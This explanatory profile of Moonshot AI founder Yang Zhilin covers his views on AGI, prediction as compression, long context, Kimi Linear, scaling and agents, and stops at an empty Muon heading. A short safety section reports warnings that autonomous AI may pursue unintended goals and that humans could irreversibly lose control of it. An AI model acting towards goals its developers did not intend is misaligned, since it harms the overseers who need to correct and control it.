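# Yang Zhilin on AGI, compression, long context, scaling and open weights

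## Who is Yang Zhilin, and what does he mean by AGI?

Yang Zhilin (Zhilin Yang on his English-language papers) is a Chinese computer scientist and founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi language models. In interviews and talks since early 2024, he has argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the thing most worth building, that predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and that most of the remaining problems depend on how much a model can take in at once. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yang uses the term more loosely, and his meaning has shifted. He drew much wider attention in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and US stocks fell (Combs, 2026, *Who is Zhilin Yang?*).

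Yang entered Tsinghua University in 2011 to study thermodynamics, according to Caixin Global, but moved to computer science, where he did research under Tang Jie, who later co-founded the rival model company Zhipu. He then did a four-year doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, during which he interned at Google Brain and Meta's research lab. He says he settled on language models in 2017, when they were mainly used to rank the candidate outputs of speech recognisers.

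Yang made his name with two 2019 papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL lengthened the stretch of text that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can use. XLNet proposed another way to train such models and beat Google's BERT on 20 language tasks, as InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026) recounts. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* calls Yang the first author of both papers, while Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) calls him co-first author of Transformer-XL. The second description is more exact, because both papers credit Yang and Zihang Dai with equal contributions, and Dai is listed first on Transformer-XL. Tech Buzz China wrongly lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, with whom Yang wrote other papers, as co-authors of XLNet.

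Before Moonshot, he co-founded Recurrent AI, which worked with Huawei on Pangu, an early large Chinese-language model. After ChatGPT's release, he spent some weeks in the United States. He estimated one night what computation, training and users would cost, and concluded that a company aiming at AGI would have to raise at least $100 million within months. Tencent News dates Moonshot's founding to 1 March 2023, while Tech Buzz China gives April.

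Some technical terms recur in nearly everything he says. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are units of text, images or other data. A text token is often a word or part of one. *Next-token prediction* means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to do this on a huge body of data. A *scaling law* is a measured pattern in how a model's prediction error falls as its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), data and computation grow. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training rewards those that succeed. *Token efficiency* is how much a model learns from each token of training data.

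The *context window* is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Lossless compression* means encoding data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. Yang borrows the word "lossless" for "lossless long context", a long window in which the model can still recall and use every detail. An *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *Open weights* are a model's trained parameters, published so that others can run and modify the model.

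### The statements and their reliability

Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, according to Caixin Global. Most of what outsiders know of his views therefore comes from a few occasions.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Interview with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology and investment publication | Full Chinese transcript; English translation |
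| 29 February 2024 | Interview with Zhang Xiaojun for Tencent News "Periscope" | Full Chinese transcript, lightly edited; English translation |
| 2024 | "First Push" podcast with the investor Cao Xi | Condensed English version |
| November 2024 | Press meeting for k0-math, a mathematical reasoning model | Partial transcript |
| Summer 2025 | Second interview with Zhang Xiaojun | Recording of about 90 minutes; machine captions in English |
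| November 2025 | Question session on Reddit | Written answers in English |
| 10 January 2026 | Talk at the AGI-Next summit, Beijing | English summary |
| March 2026 | Talk at Nvidia's GTC conference | Press summary |
| March 2026 | Interview with China Daily at the Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing | News article |

The two interviews from February 2024 are the most reliable sources because the full Chinese text exists, but their English wording still depends on the translator's choices. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yang praises "the Asian mindset towards commercialization". A more literal version would be "Eastern utilitarianism", which sounds much less commercial.

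The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, which covers the second interview with Zhang, works from machine captions, so the gist of Yang's answers is usable but not their exact English wording. It presented the conversation as new in 2026, but the content places it a year earlier, since Yang discusses Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, as the company's latest model.

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of the AGI-Next transcript but reduced Yang's formula-heavy talk to a few paragraphs. His two appearances in March 2026 dealt mostly with engineering and industry. At GTC he described Kimi's development in terms of token efficiency, long context and groups of agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026). China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises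 work* covers new model architectures and the ambitions of Chinese developers. The interviews of 2024 and 2025 are therefore the most important sources for his general view of AGI.

### Is AGI the company's only goal?

Profiles often describe Moonshot as having a single aim, AGI. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, from August 2025, reports that Yang called himself and his team stubborn AGI purists who care more about the long-term vision than the product or short-term profit. In the Periscope interview, he called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" (translated).

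The label doesn't fit well with what he had told Overseas Unicorn eight days earlier. He said that AGI and the product are "both goals in themselves", in ChinaTalk's translation, and that a company that cares too little about its users may never reach AGI.

His argument was that nearly every successful internet product came to depend on the growth of its user data. Language models did not yet do so, because each new generation of base model (the pretrained model underneath a product) made the feedback gathered on the previous one much less useful. He expected this to change as other data ran short, and thought that human preference data was already scarce. He gave the example of Midjourney, an image generator that he believed had gained more from its users' choices than it could have from a bigger model.

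If he is right, a popular product is partly a research tool, and a company doesn't have to choose between pursuing AGI and serving users. If base models keep supplying most of the improvement, users bring in revenue but do much less for the research, and spending to attract them leaves less money for training. Yang thought the shift towards user data was only a matter of time, but he gave no date, so a company can't use his argument to decide how much to spend on its product in any given year.

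How Moonshot used its staff and money is better evidence. During 2024 it stopped investing in two overseas products, the character-chat app Ohai and the video generator Noisee, and concentrated on Kimi. Yang told reporters at the k0-math meeting that the idea dated from around February or March. He said that running three businesses at once would have made Moonshot a small imitation of a large company, and that too large a team kills innovation. This sounds like a research lab protecting itself, but the product Moonshot kept was a consumer chatbot with more than 36 million monthly users, and at the same meeting Yang named user retention as the company's most important task. He defended the measure by saying that retention rises as the technology matures. That may be true, but retention can also rise for reasons unrelated to progress towards AGI.

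According to an AI-generated English digest of Caixin Global's profile, Moonshot later had to cut its heavy advertising, abandon a model called K1 and concentrate on K2, because advances by the Chinese lab DeepSeek in early 2025 had turned investors' attention from user growth back to model capability. If that timing is right, Moonshot came to look like the purist company described in profiles only after investors had begun to reward that. AI Proem dates the change to late 2024, which would mean Moonshot began to turn before investors did. Yang had acknowledged investors' influence in February 2024, when Overseas Unicorn asked him whether a model company should tell a story about AGI or about a super-app. He answered that it depends on the investors' mindset.

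The product did not stay in second place either. A column carried by Futu in April 2026 described Kimi as pursuing two very expensive projects at once: strengthening its underlying model and competing to become the place where office workers begin their tasks. By the middle of the year, Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong. So the report that AGI is its sole goal is too strong. AGI seems to be the goal that shapes the others, with the product supplying money and, if Yang's argument about user data holds, some of the learning.

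### From a forecast to a direction

Yang has given a changing list of what is still missing for AGI, but never a test for telling when it has arrived. The earliest version of the list comes from Ye Qiyi, who led the investment in Moonshot by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In TMTPost's *对话叶奇意*, Ye recalled that when they first met, in the spring of 2023, Yang summed up his goals as "LTV": long context, truthfulness and video. Truthfulness meant stopping models from inventing facts, and video would supply more data once text ran out. This is an investor's recollection three years later, but all three goals also appear in Yang's 2024 interviews.

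By February 2024, Yang had organized the list into three layers. The bottom layer was next-token prediction and the scaling law, which every lab shared and where OpenAI was ahead because it had invested for years. The middle layer held the unsolved problems of how to represent everything in a single form, as a computer does with zeros and ones, and how to get past the shortage of data. Yang compared current AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to improve itself with only the power cable plugged in. The top layer was abilities such as planning, following instructions and acting as an agent, which he expected to come from progress in the middle layer.

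He told Zhang that a model that unifies text, images and video, and a model that keeps improving without new human data, were two to three years away, possibly less. In three years, he said, there would be "some degree of AGI" (in translation), and AI would be able to do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. Those three years end in February 2027. "Some degree" is vague enough that the forecast is hard to get wrong, so the two models he described, which are more definite milestones, are a fairer test of his predictions.

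Yang also told Overseas Unicorn that "true" AGI would still need hundreds of billions of dollars, because models had to grow by at least two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times). In the same interview he put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at tens of millions of dollars. A thousand times that is tens of billions, so either models would have to grow well beyond his minimum or his estimate covers more than one training run. He gave no breakdown. Moonshot was far from being able to fund this then, and still was in 2026, when the whole company was valued at about $50 billion before new investment, according to Caixin Global. Yang concluded that the business would have to start generating the resources itself, which is a second reason he could not treat the product as a distraction.

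By November 2024, Yang sounded less enthusiastic. When asked how far away AGI was, he said that the field was still at an early stage, that models reasoned too weakly, and that their interaction with users and the outside world was too limited. He did not estimate how many years it would take.

In his second interview with Zhang, in the summer of 2025, Yang described AGI as a direction and no longer expected it to arrive in a single step. He pointed out that models already beat nearly everyone at some mathematics and programming contests, but that such wins come one field at a time and the economy takes much longer to reorganise around them, as it did with the steam engine. He also discussed the five-level scale that OpenAI introduced in 2024, which runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Yang thought models need not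 climb these levels in order. His favourite example was Anthropic's Claude, which he considered unremarkable at pure reasoning, the second level, but excellent as an agent, the third.

Treating AGI as a direction is more realistic than treating it as a destination to reach by a certain year, since abilities have arrived unevenly. But "AGI first" then rules out very little, because a company can hardly fail to be heading in a direction.

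Yang's view of whether AI resembles electricity also changed. In 2024 he expected a few leading models to command a premium for about five years, and thought that AGI would become interchangeable, like electricity, within 50 years. At AGI-Next in January 2026 he argued that intelligence is not like electricity, because tokens from different models are not equivalent, and that future models will need more "taste". The two remarks do not quite contradict each other, since they concern different time horizons, but the second is more convenient for a company that sells one of those models.

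### What he says about danger

Zhang raised the subject several times in February 2024 and got short answers. Yang thought that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had been calling for more attention to AI safety, was showing great confidence in how far the technology would grow. He did not say whether Hinton was right to worry. When Zhang asked how he would protect humanity if he ran the most powerful AI company, Yang replied that some preconditions for thinking about this were still missing, but that Moonshot would cooperate with other parts of society and build more safety measures into its models. When Zhang asked what he would least like to see happen, he named nothing and said he was optimistic.

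Yang gave a more revealing answer when Overseas Unicorn asked him about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which Anthropic has made a priority. He treated it as a question of trust, and added that a model that almost never made things up would not need it, because everything it said would be correct. That addresses only one kind of failure, because a model can state facts accurately and still act, as an agent, towards goals its developers did not intend, and accuracy alone would not reveal those goals.

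He has described concentration of power more concretely than any other danger. In AI Proem's condensed version of the "First Push" podcast, he said that AGI could free people from having to work for money and let anyone direct a film or compose music if it were developed well, but that bad development would leave AI in the hands of a few. He saw open and personalised models as a protection against that.

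By the summer of 2025 he was giving a slightly fuller answer about catastrophe. According to the machine captions, he did not expect AI to destroy civilization, though he granted that there was some risk and thought people could do a great deal to reduce it. He regarded AI as an amplifier of human civilization and expected a transition of several years in which societies would have to rethink how people earn a living.

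Yang's best-known remark about AGI comes partly from Kimi, his company's chatbot. He closed at AGI-Next by quoting a conversation with it. In ChinaTalk's summary, the chatbot's reply was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang evidently agreed, since he chose to end with it. But a chatbot's reply depends on its training and on the question, and this one came from his own company's product, so it adds no independent support to the argument.

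Many of those who fear AI most do not propose giving it up, which the argument also presents as the alternative to progress. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and colleagues warned that companies were racing to build autonomous systems without knowing how to make them reliably pursue the intended goals, and that humanity could irreversibly lose control of such systems. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to be ready to halt a system's development if it showed worrying capabilities. Much of this is compatible with Yang's 2025 position that the risk is real and that much can be done about it. He differs from them on whether safety work will be ready before the systems that need it, and on whether developers should have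 to stop if it is not.

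## Why does he tie intelligence to compression and long context?

Yang bases his confidence that AGI is within reach on his claims about compression and long context. He thinks a model that compresses data well enough has learned everything that can be learned from the data. He uses the term "lossless compression" to argue for both claims, but it means something different in each.

### Prediction as compression

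The mathematical meaning of compression comes from information theory. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text exactly. A token that the model gave probability p then takes −log₂(p) bits, so more likely tokens take fewer bits. Yang's example, in ChinaTalk's translation of the Overseas Unicorn interview, is a question asking for China's capital. A good model gives a 99% probability to "北", the first character of Beijing, which then takes about 0.015 bits. A model that had learned nothing and gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would need 15.6 bits, about a thousand times as many.

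Over a whole text the costs add up to

L = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token. A method called arithmetic coding gets within two bits of this total. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token, keeps a slice whose share of the interval equals the token's probability. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through the string "AIXI". The letter A has probability 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. The next letter, I, has probability 0.6, which leaves 0.09–0.36. The width is now 0.27, the product of the two probabilities, and −log₂(0.27) is about 1.9 bits. At the end the sender transmits a number inside the final interval. The receiver runs the same model, sees which slice the number falls into at each step, and recovers every letter. Apart from the choice of logarithm, L is also the error that pretraining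 minimises, so training a language model and improving a compressor are the same task.

Even the best model needs some bits to encode what it can't predict. Yang's example is a drinking glass that may be red or green. If both are equally likely, encoding the colour takes one bit, and no model can do better on average. An overconfident model does worse. If it gave green a 90% probability, it would need 0.15 bits when the glass was green and 3.3 when it was red, or 1.7 on average. Yang advises learning the shape of the glass, which is predictable, and giving the colours accurate probabilities.

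"Lossless long context" is a claim about a product's recall. Yang said Kimi handled long inputs, such as an article or 50 CVs, better than OpenAI's models in many cases. He said lossless compression technology made this possible, but he did not explain how.

The two meanings overlap, since a model that can recall page 3 will predict page 300 better. But good prediction on average doesn't guarantee recall. Suppose a model can encode a 100,000-token report at three bits per token. If it can't recall a ten-digit account number from the first page and has to guess it on the last, that adds about 33 bits. This is only 0.01% of the total, so the compression score barely changes even though the user gets the wrong account number.

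### The exchange with LeCun

In February 2024, days after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that modelling the world by generating pixels was wasteful and doomed to fail. Text consists of a finite set of symbols, so a model can give each possible continuation a probability, but LeCun thought doing the same was intractable for continuous, high-dimensional data such as video.

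When Zhang Xiaojun raised this with him, Yang replied that a video model also does lossless compression and does not differ fundamentally from a next-token predictor. He said video mostly records the raw world, while text records human behaviour that has already passed through the brain, which he considered the only thing that can produce intelligence. He expected models to need a mixture of both. He also thought a model that compresses very well would generate very well, and doubted that a model unable to generate could compress well.

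The distinction helps explain why language models got so far on text alone, because writers have already left out most of what doesn't matter. But it also supports LeCun's argument, because much of the information in a video, such as camera noise or the exact flutter of leaves, is like the colour of Yang's glass. A model that learned how objects fall might reduce its total prediction error only slightly, while most of its training went into details that nobody needs. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of the scene and ignoring those details. Yang showed why predicting pixels could work in principle, but he did not answer the objection that it is wasteful.

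His remark about generation is also too strong. Delétang and colleagues point out that good compression gives no firm theoretical guarantee of good output, because small errors accumulate as a model builds on what it has already generated.

### Does better compression mean more intelligence?

The early evidence comes from models that are now long out of date. Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, shrank the Wikipedia data to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also beat formats designed for images and audio, shrinking the images to 48.0%, against 58.5% for PNG, and the speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for FLAC. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and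 16.4%, but the ranking is the same. Much smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images roughly twice as large, so the ability to compress other kinds of data seems to require a bigger model, broader training or both.

These figures leave out the model's size. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and if the receiver needs those too, the "compressed" gigabyte is 140 times the size of the original. The model's size becomes negligible only when compressing an enormous amount of data.

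None of this shows that a good compressor is intelligent, since gzip also compresses text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested that larger claim on 31 public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared this with its average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher (the correlation was −0.93), and a straight line typically predicted the average score to within about three percentage points. The pattern held across models of different sizes and designs from many organisations.

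The correlation depended on matching the text to the skill. Compression of ordinary web pages predicted mathematical ability much less well than compression of mathematics papers did. More data and computation improve both compression and test scores, so the correlation cannot show that one produces the other. The study also covered only base models, not the fine-tuned ones most people use, because fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text well.

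Later work also found a link, but a logarithmic one instead of a linear one. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear linear relationship when they tested newer coding models on the earlier coding tests. Across a wider set of languages and tasks, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On that curve, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor.

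The mathematical equivalence between prediction and compression is also limited. Any predictor can be turned into a compressor, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that, if one-way functions exist, the reverse holds in general only for a restricted class of "monotone" compressors. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography assumes they exist. For example, suppose a long string of random-looking digits is followed by the short key that generated them. A compressor with access to the whole string can store just the key, but a model reading from left to right can't tell the digits from noise until it reaches the key. Next-token prediction therefore captures only the regularities that can be used when reading in order.

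Philosophers have also questioned the value of a short encoding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts Kepler's laws, which both compress and explain the record of planetary motion, with a stenographer's shorthand, which only shortens a record. Yang's thesis depends on models compressing data more as Kepler's laws do. The strong results on new text are some evidence that they do, because memorised abbreviations would not help there.

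François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects that measure altogether. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two models had the same bits per character but one had needed a hundred times as much training text, Huang and colleagues would rate them equally, while Chollet would call the one that needed less text more intelligent.

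Compression can meet part of this objection if the measurement starts before training. An untrained model can encode each piece of data before learning from it, so that the total code length includes the extra bits caused by its poor early predictions. A model that learns faster then gets a shorter code. Delétang and colleagues describe this method but did not use it, because it takes too much computation for large models. The method also measures learning on only one stream of data, whereas Chollet cares about skill at tasks the system was not prepared for. Yang has moved somewhat closer to Chollet's view since 2024, as his recent talks emphasise token efficiency.

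### Every problem as a context problem

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that every new language model design had essentially increased the usable context. Word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers, worked with about five words. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary, increased this to about 20. LSTMs, recurrent networks with better control over what they retain, reached several dozen. Transformers, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones, reached several thousand, and by early 2024 hundreds of thousands.

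The figures are rough. Yang's Transformer-XL paper reported that its model captured dependencies 80% longer than recurrent networks did and 450% longer than ordinary transformers did, so recurrent networks then reached further than ordinary transformers. His history also leaves out that transformers process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, a big practical advantage that let developers train them on far more data.

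Yang made context Moonshot's first project for two reasons. He saw large models as a new kind of computer, with context as their memory. Computer memory had grown by several orders of magnitude, and he expected a "Moore's Law" for context length. He also believed that AI's value would lie in personalisation, which required a model to keep a user's whole history in its context. He said that with a context of a billion tokens, today's problems would no longer be problems.

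A billion tokens is roughly 7,500 books of 100,000 words each. A context window that size would help when a model lacks information, such as when an assistant no longer has last month's conversation or a company's code doesn't fit. How it would help a model that makes a mistake in a one-page proof is less clear. Yang said in November 2024 that reasoning determines AI's upper limit.

The best argument for his claim is that reasoning also takes up context. A model that works through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, has to keep its earlier steps in the context window to build on them. Moonshot tested this with Kimi k1.5, which it described in a January 2025 report. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on attempts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that results on hard problems kept improving as the allowed length grew. To save computation, it stored unfinished attempts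 and continued them in a later round. The finished model solved 77.5% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In a separate comparison, a smaller model that wrote longer chains performed nearly as well as a larger one.

That supports long context, but more as space for working through a problem than as memory. A longer answer also uses more computation, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more memory from the benefit of more computation. Using "context" for both makes it much easier to call every problem a context problem.

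### The end of fine-tuning and tokenizers

Yang drew two predictions from this view. The first was that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, might disappear in the long run, because a capable model could read a user's instructions and history instead. This has largely happened for personal assistants. Products such as ChatGPT personalize their answers mainly by putting saved notes and past conversations into the context, without training a separate model for each user.

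Companies still fine-tune models for specialised work. Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*, reports that Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools, acknowledged building its latest flagship model by further developing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yang expected fine-tuning to fade but set no date, so this does not refute him. The practice has also helped to spread his company's technology.

He also thought that models might stop needing tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and read raw bytes or pixels instead. The compression experiments gave some support for this. The largest transformer that Delétang and colleagues trained themselves compressed Wikipedia to 6.4% of its size when it read single characters, and to 9.0% when it used a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. But the smallest model compressed better with the larger vocabulary.

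Reading bytes instead of tokens is difficult because it makes the input much longer. An English token covers about four bytes, so the input becomes about four times as long and ordinary attention has to compare about 16 times as many pairs of positions. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer of December 2024 reduced the computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying size, and matched conventional models of up to eight billion parameters. But tokenizers remain standard in 2026, and Moonshot still counts its training data and context windows in tokens.

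### Kimi Linear

Yang also argued for long context at AGI-Next in January 2026, citing a comparison from the first scaling-law paper, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, which measured prediction error at each position in a text. In the talk, carried by Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), he said that transformers and LSTMs do equally well over the first hundred tokens and that transformers pull ahead only after that. He said an LSTM might manage a simple translation but could never write a codebase from scratch. This comparison is stronger evidence than his list of window sizes because it measures what a model gains from the extra context.

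That gain requires a lot of computation in a transformer. Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons. Going from a million tokens to Yang's billion would multiply the work by a million. To reduce this work, Moonshot published a design called Kimi Linear in October 2025.

In most of Kimi Linear's layers, a table of numbers of fixed size, called the state, replaces the growing store of past tokens. The layer updates it at each token by the rule

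Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

Here S is the state, k is a key that works like an address, and v is the content to store there. The rule first scales down the old state by the factors α, one for each dimension, so the layer can drop some information quickly and keep the rest. It then compares what remains at address k with v and writes in a correction of strength β. This correction is the "delta" in Kimi Delta Attention. The computation per token stays the same however long the text becomes.

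A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a text that keeps growing, so these layers are not lossless. Kimi Linear therefore keeps full attention in one layer out of four, where the model can still look up exact tokens. This design still cuts the memory needed for past tokens by up to 75%.

At AGI-Next, Yang put the overall speed advantage at six to ten times for a million tokens. Two months later he gave a more cautious figure, which Li (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, reports as a five- to sixfold gain in output speed for contexts between 128,000 and a million tokens. Yang also said that Kimi Linear was the first linear-attention design to beat full attention on both short and long tasks when data and model size were the same. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, Moonshot's technical report gives Kimi Linear 84.3 and full attention 81.3 at 128,000 tokens. However, Kimi Linear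 is a hybrid that contains full attention, and the experiment used a model of 48 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter K2.

Other developers use similar designs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super combines transformer layers with Mamba-2, another method with a fixed-size state, and accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, according to the newsletter *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*.

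### How much of a long window can models use?

Moonshot's own products have not followed Yang's Moore's Law. Kimi accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch in October 2023, and Moonshot began testing two million in March 2024. The first version of K2 then offered only 128,000 tokens, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, accepts a million. A token usually covers between one and two Chinese characters, so K3's window is no longer than the one Moonshot was testing in 2024.

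He had told Zhang in February 2024, though, that a window of millions or billions of tokens means little by itself, and that one has to check how well the model reasons within it, keeps to the original information and follows instructions.

Tests have supported his view. In the simplest kind, a model has to find a sentence hidden in a long text, which it can often do by matching words. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 benchmark by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes that shortcut. The text might say that someone lives next to the Semperoper, and the model has to answer who has been to Dresden. All 13 models tested were advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of them scored less than half of what they had on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

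Newer models use long inputs much better. In December 2025, OpenAI's accuracy on a long-context test rose from about 30% to 70% with GPT-5.2. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5, on a million-token test in which a model must pick out one of eight very similar passages. Such gains within a few months suggest that developers can fix models' poor use of long inputs through training.

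Yang wanted long context so that a model could learn from years of experience with a user, which is still harder than finding a passage. At AGI-Next, Tang Jie said that models' memory and continual learning were still insufficient. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly of OpenAI, said that people did not know how to build long-term memory or whether it was possible, in ChinaTalk's translation. By then some models had offered million-token windows for almost two years. Neither Tang nor Yao described the problem as a shortage of space, though Yang could answer that a million tokens is only a thousandth of a billion.

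## Does he still think scaling is enough?

In February 2024 Yang's answer was an almost unqualified yes. He told Zhang Xiaojun that next-token prediction plus the scaling law was the only thing that worked in AI. When Zhang asked how likely the scaling law was to fail in the end, Yang answered "About 0" (in translation). He still believes in scaling, but he has changed his mind about what to scale. He now talks as much about using data and energy efficiently as about using more of them.

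He said he had learned this outlook at Google, where he gave up what he called "detailed woodcarving", meaning increasingly elaborate designs that raise a score on a small dataset. He said that nobody should use a new algorithm to solve a problem that scaling can solve, and that a new algorithm is valuable mainly because it makes scaling work better.

"About 0" is less bold than it sounds, because Yang used "scaling" broadly. In the same interview he said that the fix for invented facts was also a scaling law, but one that scaled something different, and he had told Overseas Unicorn that AI was "a pile of scaling laws". If scaling can mean increasing any ingredient, the claim that it will keep working is hard to disprove. The narrower claim that bigger models trained on more human text would keep improving is easier to test, and Yang qualified it within nine months.

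### Which designs are worth scaling?

Yang thought a design had to be both general, so that it could express every kind of problem, and scalable, so that it kept improving with more computation. He thought BERT, the Google model that his XLNet had beaten, was scalable but not general. It learns by filling in blanks in a finished text, and he said that no amount of scaling would let it write an article. He also ruled out diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They modelled pictures well, but he saw no way to turn them into a general-purpose computer. Next-token prediction was less efficient for pictures but could handle anything a developer could turn into tokens.

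Both verdicts now look too strong. LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Shen Nie and colleagues published in February 2025, combines the two methods he rejected. It starts from a blank text and fills it in over several steps, and it performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Most large language models still predict one token at a time, though, so Yang chose well even if he underestimated the alternatives.

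A mixture-of-experts model is a good example of an algorithm that makes scaling work better. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion for each token. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, describes small-scale experiments in which using 8 of 384 experts, rather than 8 of 64, cut the computation needed to reach a given error by a factor of 1.69.

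### What replaces human text?

In November 2024 Yang presented k0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning, and told reporters that pretraining had room for another half to one generation of models. He expected the leading models of 2025 to use up most of that room, and reinforcement learning to matter most after that. He still called this scaling. Pretraining relies on a fixed dataset, and people cannot write out the reasoning for every problem. With reinforcement learning, he said, people might label 100 examples and the model would do the rest itself.

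According to the Chinese technology outlet Aifaner, k0-math beat OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview on four tests, including Chinese entrance exams, but reached only 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best results on two harder sets of competition problems. On a difficult problem, the model might try eight or nine approaches without success, then combine two or three of them into a correct solution. Asked what 1 + 1 is, it checked for a trick and worked through an example with apples and another with hours before answering 2; a reward for correct answers alone does not discourage these unnecessary steps.

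Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the answer. A program can't check a research report in the same way, so for K2, Moonshot had the model grade its own work against written criteria and used results from checkable tasks to keep the grading accurate. It is much less certain that improving a grader on mathematics also makes it a better judge of reports.

By the summer of 2025, Yang was calling the shortage of good data an "objective fact", according to machine captions quoted by The AI Corner. He had expected text to run short in 2024, and images and video to postpone the problem by a year or two. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's web post announcing the model, repeated OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human data to a finite fossil fuel. The supply grows far more slowly than computation. Yang had two answers: learning more from each token, and agents.

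Yang compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a tank, cut off from the world until it gives its final answer. k0-math, which he had presented less than a year earlier, was a model of this kind. An agent can search, run code, read the result and change its plan. Both use more tokens before answering, but only the agent obtains new information, so it can look up a wrong date that more thinking wouldn't correct.

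Human text contains few examples of an agent at work, so Moonshot made its own. It simulated hundreds of fields with thousands of tools, set tasks in them, and kept the attempts that another model judged successful. This reduces the need for human examples, but developers have to build realistic environments and reliable judges. Yang, who compared coding to the fingertips of a hand, also warned against stopping at programming, which is the easiest kind of task to check.

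In March 2026, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, Yang described building large models as turning more energy into intelligence. Li reports that Yang presented the three themes of his GTC talk (token efficiency, long context and groups of agents) as ways to improve this conversion. In Kimi K2.5, a coordinating program divides a job among hundreds of agents working at the same time. Yang compared this to building a $100 billion company, which might take one person 100 years but a few hundred clever people far less.

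Running agents in parallel can finish a job sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total computation, and it helps only where parts of the job are independent. If a fifth of the job has to happen in sequence, adding agents can make it at most five times as fast. Groups of agents are therefore mainly a form of scaling, because they apply more computation to one task.

Efficiency also suited Moonshot because its hardware was limited. It trained K2 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang of Alibaba guessed that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Moonshot could not buy enough chips to close a gap that large, but it could try to get more out of the ones it had. Yang still saw value in larger models, though. The Wire China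 quoted him as saying that a model with more parameters learns faster from the same data.

### How Muon differs from Adam

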